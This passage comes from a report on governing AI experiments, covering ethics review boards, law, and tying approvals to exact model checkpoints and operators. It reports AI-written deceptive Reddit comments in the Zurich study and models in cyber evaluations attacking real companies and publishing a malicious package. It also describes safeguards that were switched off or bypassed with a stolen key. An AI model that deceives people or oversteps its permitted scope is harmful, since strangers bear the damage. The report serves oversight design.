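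The University of Minnesota's IRB took that view in a similar case, when it determined that a study by the university's researchers was not human research. The researchers had sent deliberately flawed patches to the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, to find out whether the maintainers would accept them. In April 2021, after a dispute over further patches from the university, a leading maintainer blocked its contributions and the researchers withdrew their paper. The board's reading of the rule was defensible, since the researchers described their subject as the process of reviewing patches. But the maintainers had spent time on fake contributions without agreeing to it, and the definition of human research gave them no protection.

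### Companies that the Common Rule does not bind

According to Health Information & the Law, nobody may spend federal funds on research involving human subjects unless it meets the Common Rule's requirements. Universities accept this condition in return for grants, and the agencies that have adopted the rule also follow it in their own research. An AI developer that tests its models at its own expense has usually not accepted this condition, so it may experiment on its users without IRB review if it breaks no other law.

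A few exceptions depend on the product or the place. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for experiments that involve one or more human subjects and a "test article", such as a drug or medical device. These rules apply to private companies regardless of who funds the research, so a firm testing an AI model as a medical device on patients may need IRB review. Maryland extends the federal protections to all research on people in the state. A developer may also come under a university's IRB by working with researchers there, or choose a commercial board because a journal requires ethics approval.

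Working with a university does not always lead to ethics review. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* describes the criticism Facebook received in 2014 for secretly altering people's newsfeeds to see how their friends' positive or negative posts affected their moods. Researchers at Cornell University had worked on the study, but Cornell's IRB decided that no review was needed because Facebook had conducted the experiment and the academics had only worked with the results. Nearly 700,000 people took part in the experiment, which no IRB had approved. An academic today could likewise analyse a developer's experiment without review, even if her own board would have refused to let her conduct it.

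### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison (2025) reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that a team linked to the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies in these debates from November 2024 to March 2025. The team posted 1,783 comments. The team measured success in "deltas", marks that forum members award to arguments that have changed or seriously challenged their view, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

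The forum's members did not know they were in an experiment, and its rules banned AI-written comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* describes how the researchers used a second AI to guess the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the people they were replying to from their posting histories. In the prompt for this AI, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, and told it not to worry about ethics or privacy.

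According to Swissinfo, a researcher employed by the university presented the plan to the Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. The study was the only one of four proposed tests that involved AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging". It recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, the university told 404 Media. The team then ran the study without informing anyone and broke the forum's rules.

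According to the forum's moderators, who announced the experiment to their members on 26 April 2025, the researchers changed their method after the committee's review without consulting the committee. They had planned arguments based on people's values but switched to arguments personalised for each individual. The lead researcher also left the university after the review, in September 2024, before the study began.

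The committee had few ways of dealing with either change. Its rules of procedure, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), recommend a new application when a change would turn a clear "no" on the ethics checklist into something less certain. But the leader of a study that deceives unwitting people should already have answered "yes" to the most serious questions, so making the deception more personal might not change any answers. Even the 2026 checklist has no question directly about inferring private details from what people have already posted.

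A favourable opinion can last up to 48 months, and nothing in the rules ends it if the project leader leaves the university. The committee's later guidance, *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (University of Zurich, 2025), requires at least one applicant to be a member of the faculty. If the same condition applied in 2024, the applicant met it in April but not when the experiment began in November.

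#### What the committee could enforce

Under its rules, the committee reviews a project when the project leader applies. It can give a favourable, conditionally favourable or unfavourable opinion, but the rules don't provide for monitoring approved studies or penalising anyone who ignores the committee. The university confirmed to 404 Media that the committee's assessments are recommendations and "not legally binding", which implies that even an unfavourable opinion would not have legally prevented the experiment.

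Switzerland regulates research on the human body more strictly. According to the university's guidance, studies of disease, or of how the body is built and works, fall under a federal law and must go to a cantonal ethics committee. The Zurich team needed only an opinion from colleagues because it was testing whether a language model could persuade people. It would probably have needed the committee's permission to test whether a pill made people easier to persuade.

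An American IRB could have refused the study or required a different design. But it might have done little about a researcher who left and continued elsewhere without federal money, because the Common Rule binds institutions, and someone working outside them can escape it.

#### How the university responded

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop the researchers from publishing. Retraction Watch reports that, according to the moderators, the university replied that the committee had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The committee could not block publication. The university also argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because the project had produced important insights and the risks, "e.g. trauma etc.", were minimal.

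Two days after the moderators' post, Reddit's chief legal officer announced that the company was preparing formal legal demands. The university then told 404 Media that it would investigate in detail, that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish, and that the committee intended to review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. It later told Swissinfo that no Zurich researchers or students were engaged in the project when it took place, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning, since the public statements do not explain what a warning means for someone who has left. The canton's data protection commissioner also did not know whether she should investigate the university or the individuals.

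The researchers had a serious argument for secrecy. People who know that they are arguing with an AI may respond differently, so telling them would have ruined the study, and the power of AI to change opinions matters to the public. They also checked each comment by hand before posting it. But they could still have asked the moderators, who could have kept the secret. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first, and pointed to studies they had already supported. They might well have refused this one, but the researchers would have learned of the community's objection before experimenting on it.

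OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's data to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on the forum's users. That method can't show whether a person in a live debate will change their mind, so it does not fully replace the Zurich design, but it would have been a reasonable place to start. A committee with the power to impose conditions could have required it.

The university also took a narrow view of harm when it claimed that the risks were minimal. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, pointed to the damage to the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are talking to other people. IRBs also concentrate on risks to individual participants and can easily underrate damage to a community.

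The University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026) includes a question that would now cover the case. It concerns a study's fit with the norms of the participants' community, and the checklist's notes mention online platforms. Researchers need not follow every local rule, but they should weigh and justify any departure. A "yes" to this question makes an application to the committee "recommended". Researchers can therefore still decide not to apply, unless a funder, a journal or the law requires an application.

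### Reviews that cover harm to others

Several reforms would extend review to people who take no part in a study. They differ mainly in what triggers the review and what happens to a researcher who ignores it.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review covers the effects on society that IRBs have to leave aside. It began with a university grant programme for AI research. Applicants write a short statement of the harm their project might do to society and how they will reduce it. A panel from several disciplines comments on the statement and may ask for changes. The team cannot receive its grant until it has completed the process. Because a grant application triggers the review, it comes before most of the work and also covers projects with no human subjects.

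The review's designers reported in 2021 that it had considered 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers they surveyed, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit future projects to it. This is evidence that researchers find the process tolerable and sometimes useful, but it doesn't establish that any project became safer. Researchers who depend on a funder may also rate its procedures generously.

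AI companies give their own researchers computing power rather than grants, and could withhold it until a review is complete, much as OpenAI's Control Room already holds back unapproved agent jobs. To copy Stanford, a company would have to add reviewers from outside the field, who might notice harm to outsiders that engineers overlooked.

The US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report in 2012 as a guide to ethics in computing research. Computer security researchers were studying networks of hijacked machines and large collections of other people's data, and their IRBs often decided that this work involved no human subjects. The report keeps the traditional principles of respect for persons, weighing benefit against harm, and fairness, and adds respect for law and the public interest. It also puts more emphasis on whether a study could harm people than on whether they meet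 the definition of a human subject. Under that approach, reviewers would have had to consider the open-source maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive.

The Menlo Report is guidance and gives nobody the power to refuse a study. It has influence mostly through computer security conferences, which can ask authors to explain the ethics of their experiments and reject papers whose explanations are inadequate. This gives academics a reason to consider ethics in advance, but the conferences decide after the experiment is done, and a developer that does not want to publish can ignore them.

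Institutional biosafety committees are a closer model for dangerous runs, because the hazard of the material triggers their review. Institutions that receive funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must follow the NIH guidelines for all such work, whoever funds the project. The guidelines sort experiments by risk. A few need approval from both the NIH and the local committee. Others need only the committee's approval before they begin, lower-risk experiments need only a notice to the committee when they start, and many are exempt. Each committee has at least five members, at least two of whom have no other tie to the institution and represent the surrounding community.

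A similar scheme for AI could let routine tests of a public model proceed freely, have a committee approve any run with an unreleased checkpoint and live internet access, and send the most dangerous runs to a government body. Biologists can usually name the organism and gene they are working with, but experiments on a new checkpoint are often meant to discover its capabilities. Reviewers would therefore need to classify an untested checkpoint by the capabilities it might plausibly have. Biosafety committees' authority also depends on funding, so a private laboratory that takes no NIH money may fall outside the guidelines. The committees' record is hard to measure because serious accidents are rare and an institution may not report every minor one.

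Proposals for review boards inside companies date back at least to 2013, when the law professor Ryan Calo suggested "consumer subject review boards" for firms that experiment on their customers. In 2014, Facebook announced stricter internal review for research on sensitive subjects or particular groups. A company can have such a board review any experiment, with or without human subjects, but the board has only the powers the company gives it.

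Axon, a maker of police equipment, had one of the more active AI ethics boards. In 2022, a majority of the board advised against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans for such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. The board had some influence, but only because members resigned. A board meant to authorise experiments would need the right to stop one.

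### What the law requires of each experiment

The main laws on frontier models require frameworks, reports and, in some cases, outside assessment. They don't generally require anyone to approve each experiment.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets round oversight. Developers must also explain in it how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

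This provision comes closest to an authorisation gate, but a single test probably doesn't count as extensive use. The developer also designs the review and chooses who conducts it. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, but a run could start and finish between two summaries. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A break-in at another company could fall far below that threshold, as it could under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

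SB 53 could still affect individual runs because it requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If OpenAI's framework said that every agent job needs an approved safety case, running a job without one would break the law as well as company policy, and could bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million. This also gives developers a reason to promise less, because it is much harder to show that a company has broken a general commitment to "appropriate review".

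New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues interpret the Act, SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as requiring developers to plan for the risks of internal use, carry out the plan, and report on their safeguards and the remaining risk. They propose a single reporting standard to satisfy all three.

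Under this proposal, a developer would write a report whenever it deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that the deployment was safe. The authors point out that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. A report at the start of that period would have described the model and its safeguards to a regulator. But it could not have described in detail every experiment that staff would think of later, so someone would still have had to decide on those as they arose.

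In the EU, the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter write a framework, assess severe risks throughout a model's life and send the Commission a report when they place the model on the market. They also commit to lighter evaluations at points they set in advance, for example when training has used a certain amount of computing power or when the model gains new tools. These points determine when a developer must test its model, but not who must agree to the test.

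The AI Act largely excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company that wants to test certain high-risk systems on people, such as software for selecting job applicants, must submit a plan for each test to a national authority and obtain its approval. In some countries, a plan counts as approved if the authority has not replied within 30 days. The people involved must normally give informed consent, and the test may last six months, with one possible extension. A cyber evaluation of a frontier model would not normally fall under these rules, although an agent with live internet access can also affect strangers. Lawmakers who wanted to cover such evaluations could start from these rules, which tie permission to a written plan and a fixed period.

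The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and creates no legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). Each company commits to internal controls, a team that checks whether they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

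The accord's first commitment is the most relevant to experiments. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies will monitor their models "during training and deployment" and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This describes what went wrong in July quite well. But the wording again does not clearly cover evaluations, and a company could keep the commitment through monitoring alone, without approving any run in advance. The signatories accept that turning these steps into law may make sense as the technology develops.

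The value of an outside audit depends on what the auditors can see. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues do not think either of the top two levels is feasible yet. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

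Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power and to read its governance records. An auditor with both could compare the jobs that ran with the approved ones and find any that ran without approval. The auditor would find these only after the run, but the check would make skipping approval riskier for the people responsible. They add that audit findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because an AI system can change within days of an assessment. An approval for a run could lapse in the same way.

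## Tying the approval to one exact model, configuration and operator

*Identity binding* means tying an approval to one exact model version, configuration and operator, so that it covers nothing else. Unless someone has recorded what the system was, the approval can't lapse when the system changes. A model's public name is not a sufficient record, because a provider can change almost everything about the system without changing the name.

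### What a model's name leaves out

In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model about twice the size. The company recorded the switch in its public changelog, but a researcher who missed the entry could have unknowingly tested the new model under the old name. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected the change from outside the company in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They monitored 53 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider, for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. They could match only this change directly to an announcement.

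Developers' internal names for models are no more exact. A team may use one project name for checkpoints saved weeks apart, and published documents may give only a placeholder. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses two unreleased models that Anthropic calls Model 1 and Model 2. Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, but it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers. If Anthropic later reports an incident with an internal model, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it was the model with those scores.

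The same weights also behave differently under different safeguards. Anthropic's public models run with classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes changing the classifiers so that more biologists can use the model's abilities. The model is still called Fable 5, although a question the old classifiers blocked may now get a full answer.

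A system prompt, the standing instructions a provider places before the user's text, can have a similar effect. Chauvin and colleagues recall three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates altered the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. Sampling settings such as *temperature* matter too. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, so a higher setting makes the answers more varied.

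The harness can matter more than any of these. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores for one model on one set of interactive puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, meaning the text it can draw on at each step. Both scores are genuine, but the foundation treats the lower one as the fair comparison with other companies' models. A reported score of 99.9% is incomplete unless it names the harness, and so is permission to "test Astra". If reviewers judged the danger of a cyber run from scores on a basic harness, and the team then improved the context management, the reviewers would have approved a weaker system than the one that ran.

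### What the record has to hold

A binding record lists everything that could change the model's behaviour or who is responsible for it. No published standard found so far requires the whole list, although most items are familiar from careful research practice. How much an outside researcher can check depends mainly on who runs each part.

| Item | What to record | What an outside researcher can check |
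|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the checkpoint or name of the dated snapshot, numerical precision, any fine-tuning | Everything if the researcher runs open weights; otherwise only indirect signs in the outputs |
| Safeguards | Each filter, its version and whether it is on | Some of it, by sending requests that a filter should block |
| System prompt | Full text | The researcher's own prompt, but not one the provider adds |
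| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limit, penalties for repetition | The values requested, but not the values the provider applied |
| Harness | Version of the code, tools, memory, context management | Everything, if the researcher runs it |
| Test environment | Version and permitted scope | Everything, if the researcher built it |
| Operator | Named person, credential, expiry date | Only the researcher's own access |
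| Amount | Dates and maximum number of runs | The researcher's own usage |

An outside researcher must therefore take the most important items, the weights and the safeguards, largely on trust. Even a setting the researcher chooses may not take effect. *API-TAIL* (2026), a TokenRhythm Technologies paper on auditing model providers, notes that honest providers adjust sampling settings and add default system prompts, usually without documenting it. In earlier work, the company found that one model developer's own service applied a sizeable repetition penalty.

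A developer testing its own model can check every item in the record, so it has little excuse for vagueness. It can also have software compare the record with the live system just before the run. OpenAI's Control Room already checks whether a job has an approved safety case, and a further check could cover the weights, harness and operator.

### Hashing the weights

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a fixed-length number called a hash (256 bits for SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If the approval contains the hash of a checkpoint, the software that loads the model can recompute the hash and stop the run from starting if the two differ.

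The team needs to agree on exactly which files to hash. A large model usually occupies many files, so the team can hash each one and then hash the list of results. Saving the same model at a lower numerical precision gives a different hash, which is useful because the lower precision may also change the model's behaviour. But rearranging identical weights into different files also changes the hashes, and people could learn to ignore mismatches after false alarms like this. Some fine-tuning methods store their changes in a small separate file and leave the original weights untouched, so a hash of the original files alone would miss those changes.

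Someone with only interface access can't compute the hash, because the function needs every bit of the weights and the interface returns only text. But the developer can publish the hash without revealing anything useful about the weights. If Anthropic had published one for Model 2, a later document could have shown that it concerned the same checkpoint by including the same hash, even if the company never named the model.

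A published hash also stops the developer from later presenting a different checkpoint as the one it tested, if someone with access to the weights recomputes the hash. Until then, outsiders have to trust the developer that the hash belongs to the model. Even a correct hash can't prove that the server used the matching file to answer a particular request.

### What an interface can reveal

The simplest substitute for a hash is a dated *snapshot*, a name that the provider promises to keep attached to one version of a model. An outside researcher should nearly always choose one over a general name that follows the newest version. The promise usually covers only the weights, so the provider may still change the filters or the serving software. Faults in that software can also affect the model's answers. In 2025, according to Chauvin and colleagues, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded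 Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

Some interfaces also return a provider fingerprint with each answer, a short code that is supposed to change when the provider alters the system behind the interface. Recording it takes little effort, and a new code in the middle of an experiment is a good reason to stop and investigate. An unchanged code is much weaker evidence that the system is the same, since the provider produces the code and decides which alterations change it.

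Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that open models could often name their family and developer, but gave reliable details of their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling other companies' models that they were Meta's Llama usually changed their answers.

#### Comparing two sources of text

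Statistical tests make better use of a model's answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from an interface with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Both receive the same prompts several times. The test counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same character or word fragment, then calculates

*D = (average match between two trusted answers) + (average match between two interface answers) − 2 × (average match between one of each).*

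Suppose two trusted answers match in 12 places on average, two interface answers in 14, and one of each in 10. Then *D* is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sources served the same model in the same way, *D* would be close to zero. To see how much *D* varies by chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recalculate *D*, and repeat this many times. If the real *D* is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the sources differ and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm.

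Gao and colleagues first tested the method on changes they had made themselves. They collected 250 answers from each source, an average of 10 for each of 25 prompts asking a model to continue a Wikipedia passage. The median detection rate was 77.4% for models whose text had been watermarked or whose weights had been *quantised*, meaning stored at lower precision to save money. The test detected the mildest loss of precision much less often. It detected every complete swap of one model for another, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters.

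The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 served something different from Meta's published weights. One provider's version of a Llama model differed from the original about as much as a different company's model would. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this in the paper and say they did not share their results with any provider before publication. Anyone can also repeat the audit with the published code, so the connection is not a strong reason to doubt the findings.

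A rejection can have an innocent cause, such as a different temperature setting. Cai and colleagues add that a provider can hide a real substitution by sending only some requests to the substitute. When a quantised copy answered 20% of the requests, the test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise a well-known set of audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

*API-TAIL* addresses both mixing and honest variation. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each answer from the interface would be if that model had written it. The auditor then finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch, since an honest provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together. Answers that remain very surprising after this adjustment suggest that another model wrote them. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the median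 detection rate across 16 combinations of model and request settings was 99%. The false-alarm rate was below 7% at each of 26 ordinary endpoints believed to be honest.

The method's one complete failure is more relevant to approvals than its median result. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, the method detected it in 0% of trials at a 10% substitution rate and 7% at a 25% rate. Two consecutive checkpoints of a frontier model may differ even less than two releases. *API-TAIL* also needs the weights of the claimed model, so outsiders can't use it on GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

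For closed models, the trusted answers must come from the developer's official interface. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) uses Model Equality Testing in this way on "shadow" services, third parties that resell access to well-known models. At one service, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini answered mathematics and science questions measurably differently from OpenAI's own. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. The comparison also assumes that the official interface serves the model its developer claims, which an outsider testing the developer would want to check.

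#### Watching for a change

A researcher who has done a pilot study often does not need to identify the model and may only need to know that it has not changed since. Chauvin and colleagues check for changes using prompts on which two possible first words are almost equally likely. At zero temperature a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it varies between the two. A tiny change to the weights can make one word clearly more likely. The researcher records 50 answers to each of five such prompts at the start, and later sends each prompt three more times to see whether the mix of first words has changed.

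On a benchmark of small, deliberate changes, this method could tell a changed model from an unchanged one about 90% of the time when given one of each. Hourly checks on the inexpensive endpoints in the study would have cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method for interfaces that also reveal the probability of each word. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning from one word fragment of output.

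Neither method can show what changed or whether the change matters to the experiment. They are still worth using for an outside researcher, who can run one just before and just after the approved run and publish both results.

### Proof from the hardware

Hardware attestation is meant to connect the hash to the run. Some processors contain a protected area, or *enclave*, whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip signs a statement of what software the enclave loaded, and outsiders can check the signature.

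*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave to run a benchmark for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave hashes all three and runs the test. It then signs a record that ties the hashes to the result and publishes that record in a public log. An outsider can confirm that a particular checkpoint received a particular score without seeing the weights or the questions.

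Their prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors, at about a hundredth of the speed of a graphics chip. The researchers had to quantise the model to fit it into the enclave. The enclave version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the higher-precision version on a graphics chip. The system can issue a signed record linking the original to its quantised copy, but this doesn't make the two equally capable.

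Cai and colleagues obtained much better speeds from a graphics chip with built-in protection, which reduced throughput by less than 3% when the chip handled 64 requests at once. Their result is the better guide to the slowdown to expect in use, although they tested a model small enough for one chip. Frontier models need many chips, and Schnabl and colleagues report that the technology did not extend across several chips in 2025.

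Attestation also shifts the outsider's trust to the chip's manufacturer. The developer has to publish the hash of the approved model, or the outsider has nothing to compare with the signed record. For tests of agents, the harness and its tools would have to run inside the enclave too, or someone could change them without affecting the signature. Attestation becomes worthwhile when a regulator or rival needs to believe the result. A developer can do without it for an internal gate, because the people who check the hash can also inspect the machine.

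### Who may operate the model

Anthropic gives organisations that evaluate cyber capabilities, and some early-access partners, access to models with reduced safeguards. The record should name both the organisation and the person responsible for a run, so that it's clear whom to contact if there is an alert at night.

In practice, credentials restrict access to the approved operator. The credential is usually an API key, a secret string that an interface accepts as proof of permission. Anyone who has the key can use it, including a colleague, a thief or the model under test, so Anthropic asks evaluation partners to keep keys outside the sandbox.

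When permission to use a model depends on a safeguard setting that nobody checks, the model can run without the safeguard. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed such a case, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors could not have screened out someone trying to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon.

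The cause was a software setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests. Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls as separate defences against this kind of misuse. This one setting removed the first defence and left offline monitoring without the logs it needed, and the vendors had largely taken over the access controls.

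Anthropic afterwards used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors and its own staff had sent through the platforms, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from authorised attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the authorised attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, although it depends on one model having spotted the worst cases among 133 million exchanges. Anthropic concluded that other similar gaps were now more likely to exist. It also changed its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", which ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

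In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological classifiers. An outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes, but this access had been possible for several weeks. The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights or customer data.

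A binding record could have helped in both cases if software had enforced it. In the contractors' case, the record would have required the biological classifiers to be on. Anthropic could have sent a daily harmless test request that the classifiers should block, and an answer from the model would have shown that they were off. A separate system would have needed to raise the alarm, because the flag disabled the normal log. In the case of the stolen key, the interface could have refused any request for a model that the key's approval did not name.

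A sensible credential for a run with reduced safeguards would therefore work only for one named person, one checkpoint and one safeguard setting, and would expire when the run was due to end. Anthropic has described part of this approach, saying that in August it was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new rules require. These controls address mistakes, but protecting against misuse of a stolen credential also requires the narrower limits.

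### Changes that void an approval

Developers have published little about which changes should cancel permission for a run. The closest documented practice is Anthropic's re-certification of repaired training environments, which covers the environments rather than the whole experiment. A workable rule would void the approval if any item in the binding record changed, unless the reviewers had already listed that change as acceptable. Anyone who wanted to make an unlisted change would then have to justify it.

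Changes that should always require a new approval include different weights, a safeguard switched off, a new tool, better memory or context management, wider network access and a new operator. Each can make the run more dangerous or remove the person who understood its dangers. For other changes, such as replacing a failed machine with an identical one or correcting a spelling mistake in a log, the reviewers could require only a note in the record.

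Adding a safeguard will rarely make a run more dangerous, so the safety argument may still hold. But a new filter can spoil the result by blocking the model's answers, so the reviewers responsible for the measurement should have to agree to it.

An RL run changes the weights, so the approval can instead name the starting checkpoint, the training environments and a maximum amount of training. It can also set points during the run at which the team hashes the new checkpoint and tests it again. If the model's abilities exceed what the safety case assumed, the approval should lapse even if the planned training is unfinished.

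Outside researchers will often have only statistical evidence that a provider has changed a model, and repeated tests produce false alarms. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a researcher who tests daily for 23 days has about a 69% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²³). Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change at a commercial endpoint only if it lasted at least four days. A researcher could pause the experiment after the first alarm, repeat the test with fresh samples, and treat the approval as void only if the second test also detected a change.

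#### When a snapshot disappears

Providers retire old snapshots to free computing power for newer models. If the approved snapshot is retired before the run, the approval should end too. The team may reuse much of the paperwork for the successor, but that model may be more capable, and the reviewers have seen no evidence about it. Software should return an error when it can't find the approved snapshot, because a silent redirect like Together AI's would let the experiment start on an unapproved model.

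Retiring a model after the run doesn't invalidate the result, but it may prevent anyone from repeating the experiment. If a second team runs the experiment on the successor and gets a different answer, nobody can tell whether the first result was a fluke or the change of model caused the difference. The second team should report its run as a new experiment on a new model. Before choosing a snapshot, researchers can ask how long it will remain available and leave time for a replication. When the result could influence an important decision, they can ask the developer to keep the weights and restore access on request, using the original hash to prove that it has restored the right checkpoint. The developer would also need to keep the old filters and serving software, because the weights alone would not reproduce the system the first team tested.

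## Checking the test environment and the permitted scope before the run

A binding record can name the right checkpoint but describe the wrong environment. The attacks by AI agents that Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AISI disclosed in the summer of 2026 had three different causes. Anthropic's models ran in a different environment from the one the company thought it was using. OpenAI used the environment it had planned, but the environment's restrictions failed. AISI's restrictions worked, but the scope it had allowed was too wide.

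### Anthropic: an environment that differed from the approved one

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic used exercises built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic intended them to be closed simulations and told Claude in the prompt that there was no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two companies had misunderstood each other, and the machines were connected to the internet.

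In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. In a third, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

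Nobody had tested every route to the internet before the exercises began. Testing only the machine where Claude started would not always have been enough, because the research model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack. Someone could also have searched for the fictional company's name and found the real website.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an outsider during another of the same partner's exercises. Faults of this kind had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

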